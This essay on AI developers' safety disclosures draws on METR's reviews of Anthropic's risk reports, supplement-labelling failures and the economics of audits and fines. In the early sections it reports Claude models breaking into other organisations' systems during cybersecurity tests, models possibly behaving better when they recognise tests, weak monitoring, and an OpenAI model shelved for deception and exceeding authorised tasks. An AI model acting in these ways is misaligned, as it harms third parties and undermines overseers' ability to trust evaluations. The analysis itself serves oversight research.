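METR had two major objections to the case for Opus 4.6. First, the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better than usual, which would make the tests of its goals less informative. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities.

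METR nonetheless agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It said it would otherwise have been less confident. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR (2026) advises readers to start with its comments on the original 11 February version.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented.

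The employee survey was again the main problem. METR criticised its size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that can matter in a small survey. METR also thought the argument had a gap, because AI might speed up research enough to be dangerous well before it could do all the work by itself.

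METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report had not shown this. This matters because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before such evidence exists. If a future model were dangerous, a similar survey might produce equally reassuring answers.

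**October 2026.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August made a longer argument based on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic also listed limitations, acknowledging that its models might recognise tests more often and have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

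Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

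METR also concluded from examples in the internal version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Of METR's criticisms, this one bears most directly on whether the public can trust what it reads. Careful readers can spot a weak argument in the report, but readers of the public version had no way to discover that the missing examples would make the monitoring look worse.

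If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it may not be low for their successors. That concern is pressing if the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR thinks is plausible.

Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and let it publish its criticisms, so Anthropic's reports have been checked unusually thoroughly. Similar weaknesses in other companies' reports could easily go unnoticed, so these reviews don't show that Anthropic's documents are worse.

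### The transcripts Anthropic missed

Anthropic discovered one of its own errors while preparing evidence for METR. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning the roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

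Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, explains that the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts. The search missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across this set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

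Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it isn't conclusive. It rediscovered all four known incidents, which is a useful check on the method. However, all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and had the same cause, a faulty configuration that connected Claude to the internet when it was supposed to be offline. Finding them again is weaker evidence that the search would catch an incident that looked quite different. Anthropic also used its own model to review its models' behaviour, and outsiders can't repeat the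 work without the transcripts.

The January incident happened before Anthropic published its February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and before METR said in March that the model's record in public use was somewhat reassuring. METR was referring to major incidents after release, so its statement was not wrong, but nobody involved appears to have known then that an early version of the same model had broken into a real system during a test. The missed transcripts support the recommendation in METR's first review that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents, because otherwise a statement that it had found none would not be very convincing.

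Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the fourth incident, explaining why the first search had failed and notifying the affected parties. It might well have corrected the error without METR, but it found the missing transcripts only because an outsider was going to see them.

### Bad news that developers published themselves

Developers sometimes disclose their own failures. Anthropic's August risk report admits several problems that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of them: Anthropic had exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The first is the same kind of problem that METR's questions had uncovered a year earlier, but this time Anthropic discussed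 it in its own report.

Anthropic's decision in August to raise its misalignment rating to "low" also counts in its favour, since a company that cared only about appearances would have left the rating alone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, describes a second upward revision, which received less attention. Anthropic raised its rating for help with existing chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block requests for such help.

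That revision is evidence of honesty, but it also shows that an honest document can be unreliable. Anthropic had published a risk rating without knowing about a weakness in one of the relevant safeguards, and its readers could not have known either. The weakness lasted for most of a year. Someone would have had to test the filters regularly to catch it, since the people writing the report believed the filters were working.

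OpenAI has acted on unfavourable results at some commercial cost. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

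OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its internal tests can stop a release, at least when the results are bad enough. It is weaker evidence about the system cards of the models OpenAI releases, because outsiders don't know how close those models came to failing. Astra's results would have allowed a comparison, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish them.

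## Which failures of supplement labelling carry over to AI, and which do not?

Supplement labelling has failed in at least eight ways since 1994. AI developers' safety documents have failed in four of the same ways, and partly in a fifth. The other three failures could easily happen in AI, but nobody has shown that they have.

| Failure | How it happens | A test that would reveal it | AI counterpart |
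|---|---|---|---|
| Wording too vague to be false | The law punishes false claims, so the safest claim is one that no result could contradict | Ask the author what result would prove the claim wrong | Documented |
| Evidence about a different product or version | Citing a similar product is cheaper than testing the one on sale | Match the name, dose or version in each study to the product | Documented |
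| Favourable evidence selected | The maker decides what goes into the file | Search independently for contrary results, and ask for a list of every test the maker ran | Partly documented |
| An attestation with nothing behind it | A signature costs nothing if nobody asks for the evidence | Demand the file without warning, and check that it is older than the signature | Plausible |
| Filings that no official reads or can find | The law makes companies file but gives no official the time or tools to read | Pick products at random and ask the agency for their filings and what staff did with them | Plausible |
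| Documents that contradict each other | Different people write them at different times for different readers | Compare the documents line by line | Documented |
| A disclaimer or filing mistaken for approval | Buyers assume that officials check whatever is on sale | Ask buyers what the regulator did before the product went on sale | Plausible |
| A standard written by the firm it binds | The firm can set an easy standard, or relax it later | Compare successive versions and list every change | Documented |

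A single known case is enough to count as documented, so the last column doesn't show how common each failure is.

### Failures with known AI cases

Vague wording is the easiest failure to find in both fields. A supplement maker prints "supports immunity", and an AI developer promises to act on "severe" risks without saying how to measure severity. If neither the developer nor its critics can describe a result that would contradict a statement, it should not count as evidence of safety. A regulator can apply this test using only the disclosure.

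AI developers have been more open than supplement makers about relying on evidence from another version. Only about 2% of the human studies that supplement makers sent to federal investigators had tested the product itself, and a shopper couldn't have known. Anthropic stated that its case for Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's similarity to Opus 4.5, so METR could examine that argument and find it weak. Matching versions can still be difficult because, as Reuel and colleagues note, the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources.

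OpenAI's framework and its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex seemed to contradict each other about when special safeguards applied. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that developers had replaced nine policy files with altered text but kept the same web address or version label. Two readers with genuine copies of the same version could therefore disagree about what a developer had promised.

Supplement makers judge whether their own evidence is good enough, but Congress decided which claims they may not print. AI developers write their own safety thresholds and precautions, as well as the rules for changing both. Zhu mainly studies how developers change these standards. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of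 the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The developers' accounts missed 64% of the changes, or 30% on a more lenient standard that gives credit for naming the right kind of commitment without saying how it changed. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The accounts missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, but only 52% of those that strengthened one.

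The three-quarters figure is probably somewhat high, because Zhu counted any change that was stricter in one respect and looser in another as a weakening. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. But the difference in how often developers mentioned good and bad changes is hard to explain as carelessness, and developers could easily fix it. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the mark-up showed all five material changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

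Selective evidence is harder to identify. Anthropic's public risk report for August lacked examples that made its monitoring look weaker, so unfavourable details do get left out. But no AI developer is known to have run several safety tests and published only the best result. Outsiders would struggle to prove it because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Developers also leave out what others would need to repeat their tests. Reuel and colleagues found that where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%.

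*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers have reasons to disclose selectively. It proposes requiring a model's card, licence and acceptable-use policy to agree, which would make a misleading card harder to sustain. But a developer could still leave the same awkward fact out of all three.

### Failures that are only plausible so far

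No AI developer is known to have certified that it had evidence when it had none. The closest case is Anthropic's mistaken but apparently sincere assurance to METR about pressure on its model's chain of thought.

Outsiders can't tell whether California officials read the summaries that developers send them about internal use, because the summaries are confidential. The public already has trouble finding some other documents. Zhu reports that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its scaling policy, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

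Many patients think that officials have vetted their supplements. AI users may believe the same of a model whose developer has filed a report with the state or shown its evidence to METR, but this is a guess, and someone would have to survey users to check it.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have argued that buyers can deal with much of this themselves by assuming the worst of any firm that keeps quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both set out this argument.

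Suppose three firms sell sleep supplements. If buyers knew what was in the bottles, they would pay $30 for firm A's, $20 for B's and $10 for C's. Each firm can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. If all three say nothing, buyers can't tell the bottles apart and pay the average, $20.

| Firms still silent | What buyers pay for a silent firm's bottle | Who gains by disclosing |
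|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $20 | A, whose bottle is worth $30 |
| B and C | $15 | B, whose bottle is worth $20 |
| C | $10 | Nobody |

A discloses because it gains $10. Buyers then know that a silent firm must be B or C and will pay only $15, so B discloses too. Only C stays silent, so buyers can infer its quality. Economists call this unravelling.

Grossman showed that the argument works even for a seller with no rivals. If a seller says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. In Milgrom's version, a salesman may conceal data but not misreport it, and the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than tell the buyer everything relevant.

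Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure is free. He told readers to view this conclusion "with extreme caution" where disclosure is not free, and it is not free for supplements or AI.

### Where the argument breaks down

Grossman assumed that buyers could check a seller's statement after the sale at no cost. Anyone can count apples, but a shopper can't measure the melatonin in a supplement, and a ChatGPT user can't inspect OpenAI's internal logs. Some statements are too vague for anyone to verify, such as "supports immunity" on a supplement label or, in Grossman's example, a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world".

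Unravelling also requires disclosure to be cheap. Suppose disclosure costs each of the three firms $6. A still discloses, because $24 is better than $20. But B would keep only $14 by disclosing, and it can get $15 by staying silent alongside C, so the unravelling stops after A. Disclosure might harm an AI developer by showing rivals how it trains its models or showing attackers where its safeguards are weak.

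*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that costs don't always prevent full disclosure. If silence might conceal an enormous loss, buyers may value a silent firm so little that disclosure becomes more profitable. This may not apply to catastrophic AI risk, because most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe aren't the developer's customers. Someone who wouldn't swallow a capsule they suspect is poisonous may still pay for a model that writes excellent code, even if they suspect it could help someone build a weapon.

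The argument also requires that firms know the quality of their own products, and that buyers know this. Suppose three more firms join the market without ever having tested their bottles, which are worth $20 on average. A and B disclose as before, but C can now hide among the untested firms, because buyers can't tell which of the four silent firms has something to conceal. Those four firms' bottles are worth $17.50 on average, so C gets $7.50 more than its bottle is worth. Bertomeu and colleagues trace this idea to economic models from the 1980s, in which an informed firm can pretend to know nothing.

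AI developers can easily feign ignorance, because they often really don't know. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, which was probably true. But a developer with a worrying result could say the same thing, and outsiders could not tell whether it was true.

Milgrom also pointed out that when a buyer can absorb only some of the data, the salesman can report the most favourable items, and this can work even on a sceptical buyer. Few people will read all of a 200-page system card, so the developer's choice of what to put in the summary matters a great deal. Milgrom's main result also assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do.

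Real people are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants held private information and could reveal or withhold it. They tended to withhold bad news, and many recipients were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the same concern to model cards and compares them with food labels. When nutrition labelling was voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to label them and makers of less healthy ones often didn't.

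Disclosure laws still have a purpose, as Grossman himself recognised, when buyers "literally" have "no idea of what to ask". Before July 2026, few people outside the AI companies would have thought to ask whether a developer's agents had broken into another company during a test. But Grossman also warned that a broad duty to disclose, backed by lawsuits, could lead sellers to publish so much that nobody could find the important parts.

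### Products that buyers can't judge even after use

Feedback matters less when buyers can learn about quality by using the product, as they often can. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they judge by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. Immune supplements are an example, since someone who takes one and has no colds all winter doesn't know whether it helped.

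Users of a chatbot soon find out whether it writes good code, but not whether its safeguards would stop a competent terrorist. A year without an attack would not settle the question, because that is the most likely outcome with strong safeguards, and quite possibly with weak ones too.

The standard example of a credence good is a car repair. The driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study which found that an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. In the paper's model, the market keeps experts honest if several conditions hold, including that customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for doing too little. Under US supplement law, buyers can't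 see the evidence behind a structure/function claim, and a buyer who catches a cold can hardly prove that the supplement was to blame.

*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models two competing repair shops and finds no equilibrium without fraud. Fraud persists because customers don't know which repairs they need and it is cheaper for one firm to both diagnose the problem and fix it. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it assesses how dangerous its model is and then profits from releasing it. The analogy is loose, since the paper is about unnecessary repairs and Chiu and Karni deny that their model is general. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that competition alone will keep developers' safety claims honest.

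When quality costs too much to verify, Grossman suggested that sellers offer a warranty against something everyone can see, such as a breakdown. This works for cars because breakdowns happen often enough to reveal bad cars and cost little enough for the maker to cover. A catastrophe caused by AI would be rare, and the developer might be unable to pay for it.

### How AI differs from supplements

AI developers should be easier to supervise because there are so few of them. Zhu found only twelve with published frameworks, while the FDA oversees roughly 100,000 supplements. A small office could read all twelve developers' frameworks and system cards, so filings need not go unread as they do with supplements. The leading developers can afford thorough testing, and a regulator can find them, unlike many sellers of spiked capsules. But rich companies can also lobby against strict rules, as they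 did in California. Brundage and colleagues add that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use their private information.

Outsiders can test a released model more easily than a supplement, because checking a melatonin gummy takes a laboratory, while anyone with an account can put the same question to a chatbot a hundred times. This helps them check claims about how a public model behaves, but not claims about internal monitoring or about what the model can do without safeguards. Repeated questioning is also less conclusive than a laboratory measurement of melatonin, since a model that gives a hundred harmless answers may still give a harmful one.

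Ignorance is a worse problem in AI than in supplements. Creekside didn't know that its children's sleep aid contained more than six times the labelled dose, but it could have found out by paying for a test. An AI developer may have no test that would settle whether its model has dangerous aims. A signed declaration is then less reliable, because an honest signer can easily be wrong. Penalties for lying do little to prevent such errors, and a developer that expects bad news may prefer not to investigate thoroughly.

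AI models also change faster than the documents that describe them. A developer can alter the model, the software around it or its safeguards, and people find new ways to use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". Supplement batches vary too, but a bottle's contents stay the same after purchase. Fast changes can also help, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas bad capsules remain with the people who bought them. The developer can't do this for copies of the model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

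A model may behave differently because it recognises a test, a possibility METR raised about Opus 4.6. Nothing in the supplement record resembles this, since a capsule contains the same dose in the laboratory as at home. If a model behaves better under observation, the results are too reassuring, and repeating the test won't average the error away. Outside testers face the same difficulty, which weakens the best advantage AI has over supplements.

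A supplement is harmless until someone takes it, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, as well as the products it sells. Customers and independent researchers can't test an unreleased model, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish a transparency report on it.

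## How often must declarations be checked, and how large must penalties be?

When only a developer's staff can see the evidence behind a claim, a regulator has to rely partly on the developer's fear of being caught. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) worked out how much deterrence a law needs. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. An offender therefore compares the gain with the expected punishment, which is the punishment multiplied by the probability of conviction.

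The chance that a false declaration is caught depends on two probabilities. The audit rate, q, is the chance that someone other than the developer checks the declaration. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a check of a false declaration finds and proves the falsehood. The developer gains G from the lie. If the regulator proves the lie, the developer pays a fine, F, and suffers other losses, R, such as lost customers.

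The developer collects G either way and loses F + R with probability q × d. On average, then, it ends up with G − q × d × (F + R). Lying doesn't pay if that amount is zero or less, which gives the basic condition for deterrence:

q × d × (F + R) ≥ G

Suppose a developer discovers a fault just before a release and would save $50 million by hiding it. The regulator checks one declaration in ten, a check of a false declaration proves the lie half the time, and the developer would lose no customers if caught. The developer then has a 5% chance of being fined, so the fine must be at least $50 million ÷ 0.05, or $1 billion, to deter the lie. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented, but they show how quickly the necessary fine grows when checks are rare or weak.

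| Audit rate (q) | Detection probability (d) | Chance that a liar pays | Smallest fine that deters a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | $50 billion |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | $1 billion |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | $200 million |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | $100 million |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | about $56 million |

Lost business can replace part of the fine. In the second row, a $600 million fine is enough if exposure would also cost the developer $400 million in sales. But a regulator can't set the lost business, R, because it depends on whether customers hear about the lie and care about it.

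California's SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million per violation. Even if the state checked every declaration and proved half of the lies, one maximum fine would deter only lies that gain a company less than $500,000. Every company the state can fine takes in that much within nine hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a $10 million maximum among the provisions cut from the bill. Under the same assumptions, a fine of that size would deter only gains under $5 million.

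The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is a far stronger deterrent. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, it would be €600 million. If the Commission checked every declaration and proved half of the lies, a fine of that size would deter lies that gained the developer up to €300 million. If the Commission checked only one declaration in ten, that limit would fall to €30 million.

### What counts as one violation?

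SB 53 doesn't define a violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If the state checks every declaration and proves half of the lies, the court would have to count 100 violations at $1 million each to deter a lie that gains the developer $50 million. If the state checks one declaration in ten, the court would have to count 1,000.

Suppose a developer makes the same false claim in a system card, a launch announcement, an interview and a statement about its framework. If a court counted each statement, there would be four violations and a maximum fine of $4 million. If it counted each day the card stayed online, there would be more than 100 violations in just over three months. But SB 53 forbids "making" a false statement, and a court might not accept that leaving one online means making it again every day. If it counted each reader, the fine would be enormous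 within hours.

Counting violations by reader or by copy is plausible. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, yet in 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation, under that law and a related one on false advertising. The attorney general's current suit against OpenAI also relies on the unfair competition law, which could in principle cost the company much more than SB 53, even though its penalty per violation is much smaller.

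Letting a judge decide how many violations occurred is a poor deterrent, because a developer deciding what to publish can't tell whether it risks $1 million or $1 billion. The legislature could instead set a penalty for each day between when a developer discovers an error and when it corrects it. A developer that corrected a mistake promptly would pay little, while one that kept quiet for a year would owe up to $365 million.

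### Why not check rarely and fine heavily?

Checks cost the state money, while a fine moves money from the offender to the state. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a regulator can halve its audits, double the fine and deter just as much lying for less. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, the cheapest policy is to make the probability of conviction almost zero and the punishment very large. He thought this reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them harshly.

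Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on offending than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means the offenders liked taking risks. Studies of such crimes are a poor guide to corporate disclosure, but a developer that is losing a race may also prefer a small chance of ruin to the certainty of falling further behind. The manager who approves a misleading card may also have left the company before a fine is imposed.

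A very large fine can also make conviction less likely because, as Becker noted, judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Suppose a legislature raises the fine from $200 million to $1 billion, and courts respond by demanding so much more proof that d falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A developer facing a check expects to lose $100 million in both cases, so the higher fine adds no deterrence.

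A company also cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, and the same applies to fines. A developer worth $300 million treats a $1 billion fine as a $300 million fine, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest. With a 5% chance of paying, it expects to lose only $15 million, so a lie that would earn it $50 million looks profitable. To deter that lie, the regulator would have to check at least a third of the developer's declarations, assuming that checking a false declaration proves the lie half the time.

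This is less of a problem for the richest AI developers than for smaller ones. But SB 53 doesn't fine the smaller ones, so even with more frequent checks, only the risk to their reputations would deter them from lying.

The condition for deterrence also assumes that the developer knows its claim is false. Many false claims in system cards are honest mistakes, and a fine large enough to deter rare liars could be very hard on honest companies. Suppose one honest card in ten contains a mistake that a court would treat as a lie. With a $1 billion fine and a 5% chance of paying for a false claim, an honest developer would expect to lose $5 million per card. It could avoid much of that cost by writing vaguer cards, which would make d smaller for everyone.

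SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith deals with much of this problem. The state can still punish carelessness, which a fine can deter in the same way as lying. For carelessness, the gain, G, is the money the developer saved by not checking its claim. If proper checks would have cost $2 million, the fine can be one twenty-fifth of the fine needed for a lie that gains the developer $50 million, at the same audit rate.

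### Higher fines can lead to fewer inspections

So far, the audit rate has been fixed. In practice, a regulator chooses how often to inspect, and it has less reason to inspect if it expects developers to be honest. Game theorists study this problem as the "inspection game".

Suppose again that a lie is worth $50 million to the developer and an inspection proves it half the time. The fine is $200 million. The regulator spends $1 million on each inspection and values proving a lie at $10 million. The table shows what each side gains or loses on average.

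| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lies | Developer loses $50 million; regulator gains $4 million | Developer gains $50 million; regulator gains nothing |
| Developer tells the truth | Developer gains nothing; regulator loses $1 million | Neither gains anything |

There is no stable outcome in which each side always makes the same choice. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would tell the truth and the inspections would waste money, but if the regulator stopped, the developer would lie. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other no reason to change. The regulator inspects half the time, so the developer does equally well by lying or telling the truth. The developer lies a fifth of the time, so the $4 million the regulator gains by inspecting when the developer lies offsets the $1 million it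 loses by inspecting when the developer is truthful.

If the fine doubles to $400 million, a liar who faces an inspection loses $150 million on average, so the regulator needs to inspect only a quarter of the time to make lying unprofitable. But the regulator's own costs and benefits haven't changed, so it is still willing to inspect only if the developer lies at least a fifth of the time. The developer therefore still lies a fifth of the time, and the only effect of the higher fine is to halve the number of inspections.

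In equilibrium, the inspection rate is G ÷ (d × (F + R)), so it falls as the fine rises. The rate of lying is c ÷ (d × B), where c is the cost of an inspection and B is what the regulator gains by proving a lie, so it doesn't depend on the fine. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used this result to criticise policies that rely on harsher penalties alone.

Cheaper inspections and better detection do reduce lying in this model. Letting the regulator keep the fines would too, since B would then rise with F, but it would also give the regulator a reason to find violations where there were none.

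The result holds only if the regulator decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If it instead commits in advance to inspecting slightly more than half of all declarations, a $200 million fine stops the lying. With a $400 million fine, inspecting slightly more than a quarter is enough. Higher fines therefore reduce the number of inspections needed, but only if the regulator keeps inspecting when it expects to find nothing.

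That promise is hard to keep. If the policy works, inspectors will report years of clean results, and a legislature looking for savings will question their funding. Real officials don't calculate as neatly as the players in the game, but they do neglect rules that seem unimportant, as the FDA did with the placement of the supplement disclaimer. A legislature could reduce the danger by writing a minimum audit rate into law and requiring the regulator to choose which declarations to audit by public lottery.

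### How many claims should a checker test?

A regulator that audits a system card has to decide how much of it to check. Suppose a card contains 200 verifiable claims, five of which are false, and the regulator picks 20 at random to check. The first pick is a true claim with probability 195/200, the second with probability 194/199 if the first was true, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 59% chance of picking only true claims, so the sample contains at least one false claim about 41% of the time.

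A checker may fail to prove that a false claim in the sample is false, especially if the evidence is ambiguous or the developer controls it. The last column assumes that the checker has a 50% chance of proving it for each false claim in the sample.

| Claims checked, out of 200 | Chance that the sample contains at least one of the five false claims | Chance of proving at least one false |
|---|---|---|
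| 20 | 41% | 23% |
| 60 | 84% | 56% |
| 90 | 95% | 72% |

The last column is the detection probability, d. Checking 60 claims gives a d slightly above the 50% used in the earlier examples, so even 50% requires quite a thorough audit.

These odds assume five false claims. If a card contains only one, a random sample of 60 will include it 30% of the time. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous result may need only one false sentence, so a checker shouldn't rely on random sampling alone. The checker could verify every claim that the release decision depends on, such as the results for each danger threshold, and take a random sample of the rest. The random sample still matters because a developer that knew which claims would go unchecked could put its false ones among them.

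To catch omissions, the checker should also sample from a list of every test the developer ran. Some system would have to record each test as it began, because a list the developer could edit before the check would be of little use.

Even with good sampling, d may be low for the claims that matter most. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. They can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. If such an audit would prove a lie only one time in ten, deterring a lie that gains the developer $50 million would take a $500 million fine, even if every release were audited.

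### Using a small number of audits well

A regulator with few inspectors can concentrate on companies that have broken the rules before. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, tried to explain why many American factories obeyed pollution rules although inspections and fines were rare. In his model, the regulator inspects firms with bad records more often than firms with good ones. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into the frequently inspected group and can leave it by complying.

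Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and the regulator can audit 12 of the 40 releases. With a $200 million fine, a $50 million gain from lying and a 50% chance that an audit proves a lie, the regulator must audit 50% of a developer's releases to deter it from lying. If the regulator spreads its audits evenly, the rate is only 30%, and every developer has a reason to lie. If five developers are in the strict group, the regulator can audit ten of their 20 releases and two of the other 20. The same 12 audits then deter half of the developers from lying, instead of none.

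The other half still lie, because an audit rate of 10% is too low to stop them. Harrington's method makes better use of a limited budget, but regulators still need an adequate one. The method could deter more developers if the strict group also faced some other penalty, such as a delay before each release. It works best for frequent, minor violations. If a developer's first serious lie concerned a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, moving the company to a stricter group afterwards would do little to limit the harm. A developer may also have a clean record only because nobody has checked its declarations.

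Regulators can also save on audits by charging less for violations that companies report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose the fine is $1 billion and a violator has a 5% chance of paying it, so staying silent costs $50 million on average. If the regulator charges $49 million to anyone who confesses, a violator does slightly better by confessing, and the regulator learns about the violation without having to find it. Breaking the rules is hardly more attractive than before.

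A smaller penalty for self-reported violations would be particularly useful for AI developers' honest mistakes, which they may discover months after publishing a model card. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains no such discount. The attorney general could choose to be lenient, but a company would have no guarantee of it. Any discount should end once an investigation has begun, or developers will wait to see whether they are investigated before reporting.

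The threat of lost sales discourages developers from lying in the first place, but it also discourages them from correcting a false declaration later. Suppose public exposure would cost the developer $200 million in sales, on top of the $1 billion fine. With a 5% chance of being caught, staying silent costs $60 million on average (5% of $1.2 billion). A public confession costs at least $200 million, so the developer will stay silent even if the regulator cancels the whole fine.

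A confidential report to the regulator avoids most of that loss, so a discount can work. California already exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law. But confidentiality keeps the public from learning of the problem, at least at first. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the facts after a delay or without the company's name, though with so few developers, many readers would guess it.

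### What tax audits in Denmark found

Researchers can't easily measure lying in system cards, but *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured it in tax returns. In a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

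Danish employers report wages directly to the tax authority, and banks report interest. The audits found that people evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that a third party had reported. For income that only the taxpayer reported, such as the profits of a small business, the figure was roughly 40%, and the true figure may have been higher because auditors can miss cash. Third parties report most Danish income, which kept the overall evasion rate low.

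Kleven and colleagues also found that earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, where they had room to cheat, but had no effect on income that a third party reported. The tax authority sent the letters at random, so differences between small-business owners and employees can't explain the letters' effect.

The deterrence condition fits these results well. If an employer has already reported a salary, a computer can compare it with the employee's tax return, so a false figure is almost certain to be discovered even without an audit. For self-reported income, discovery depends on an audit, which may never happen. Raising the audit rate therefore makes a difference only for self-reported income.

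Most of the information in a system card is like income that only the taxpayer reports. But other parties have records of some facts. A cloud company knows how much computing power it supplied to a developer, outside testers have their own copies of their results, and Hugging Face had its own evidence of the July intrusion. If these parties sent their records directly to a regulator, officials could compare them with every declaration with little effort.

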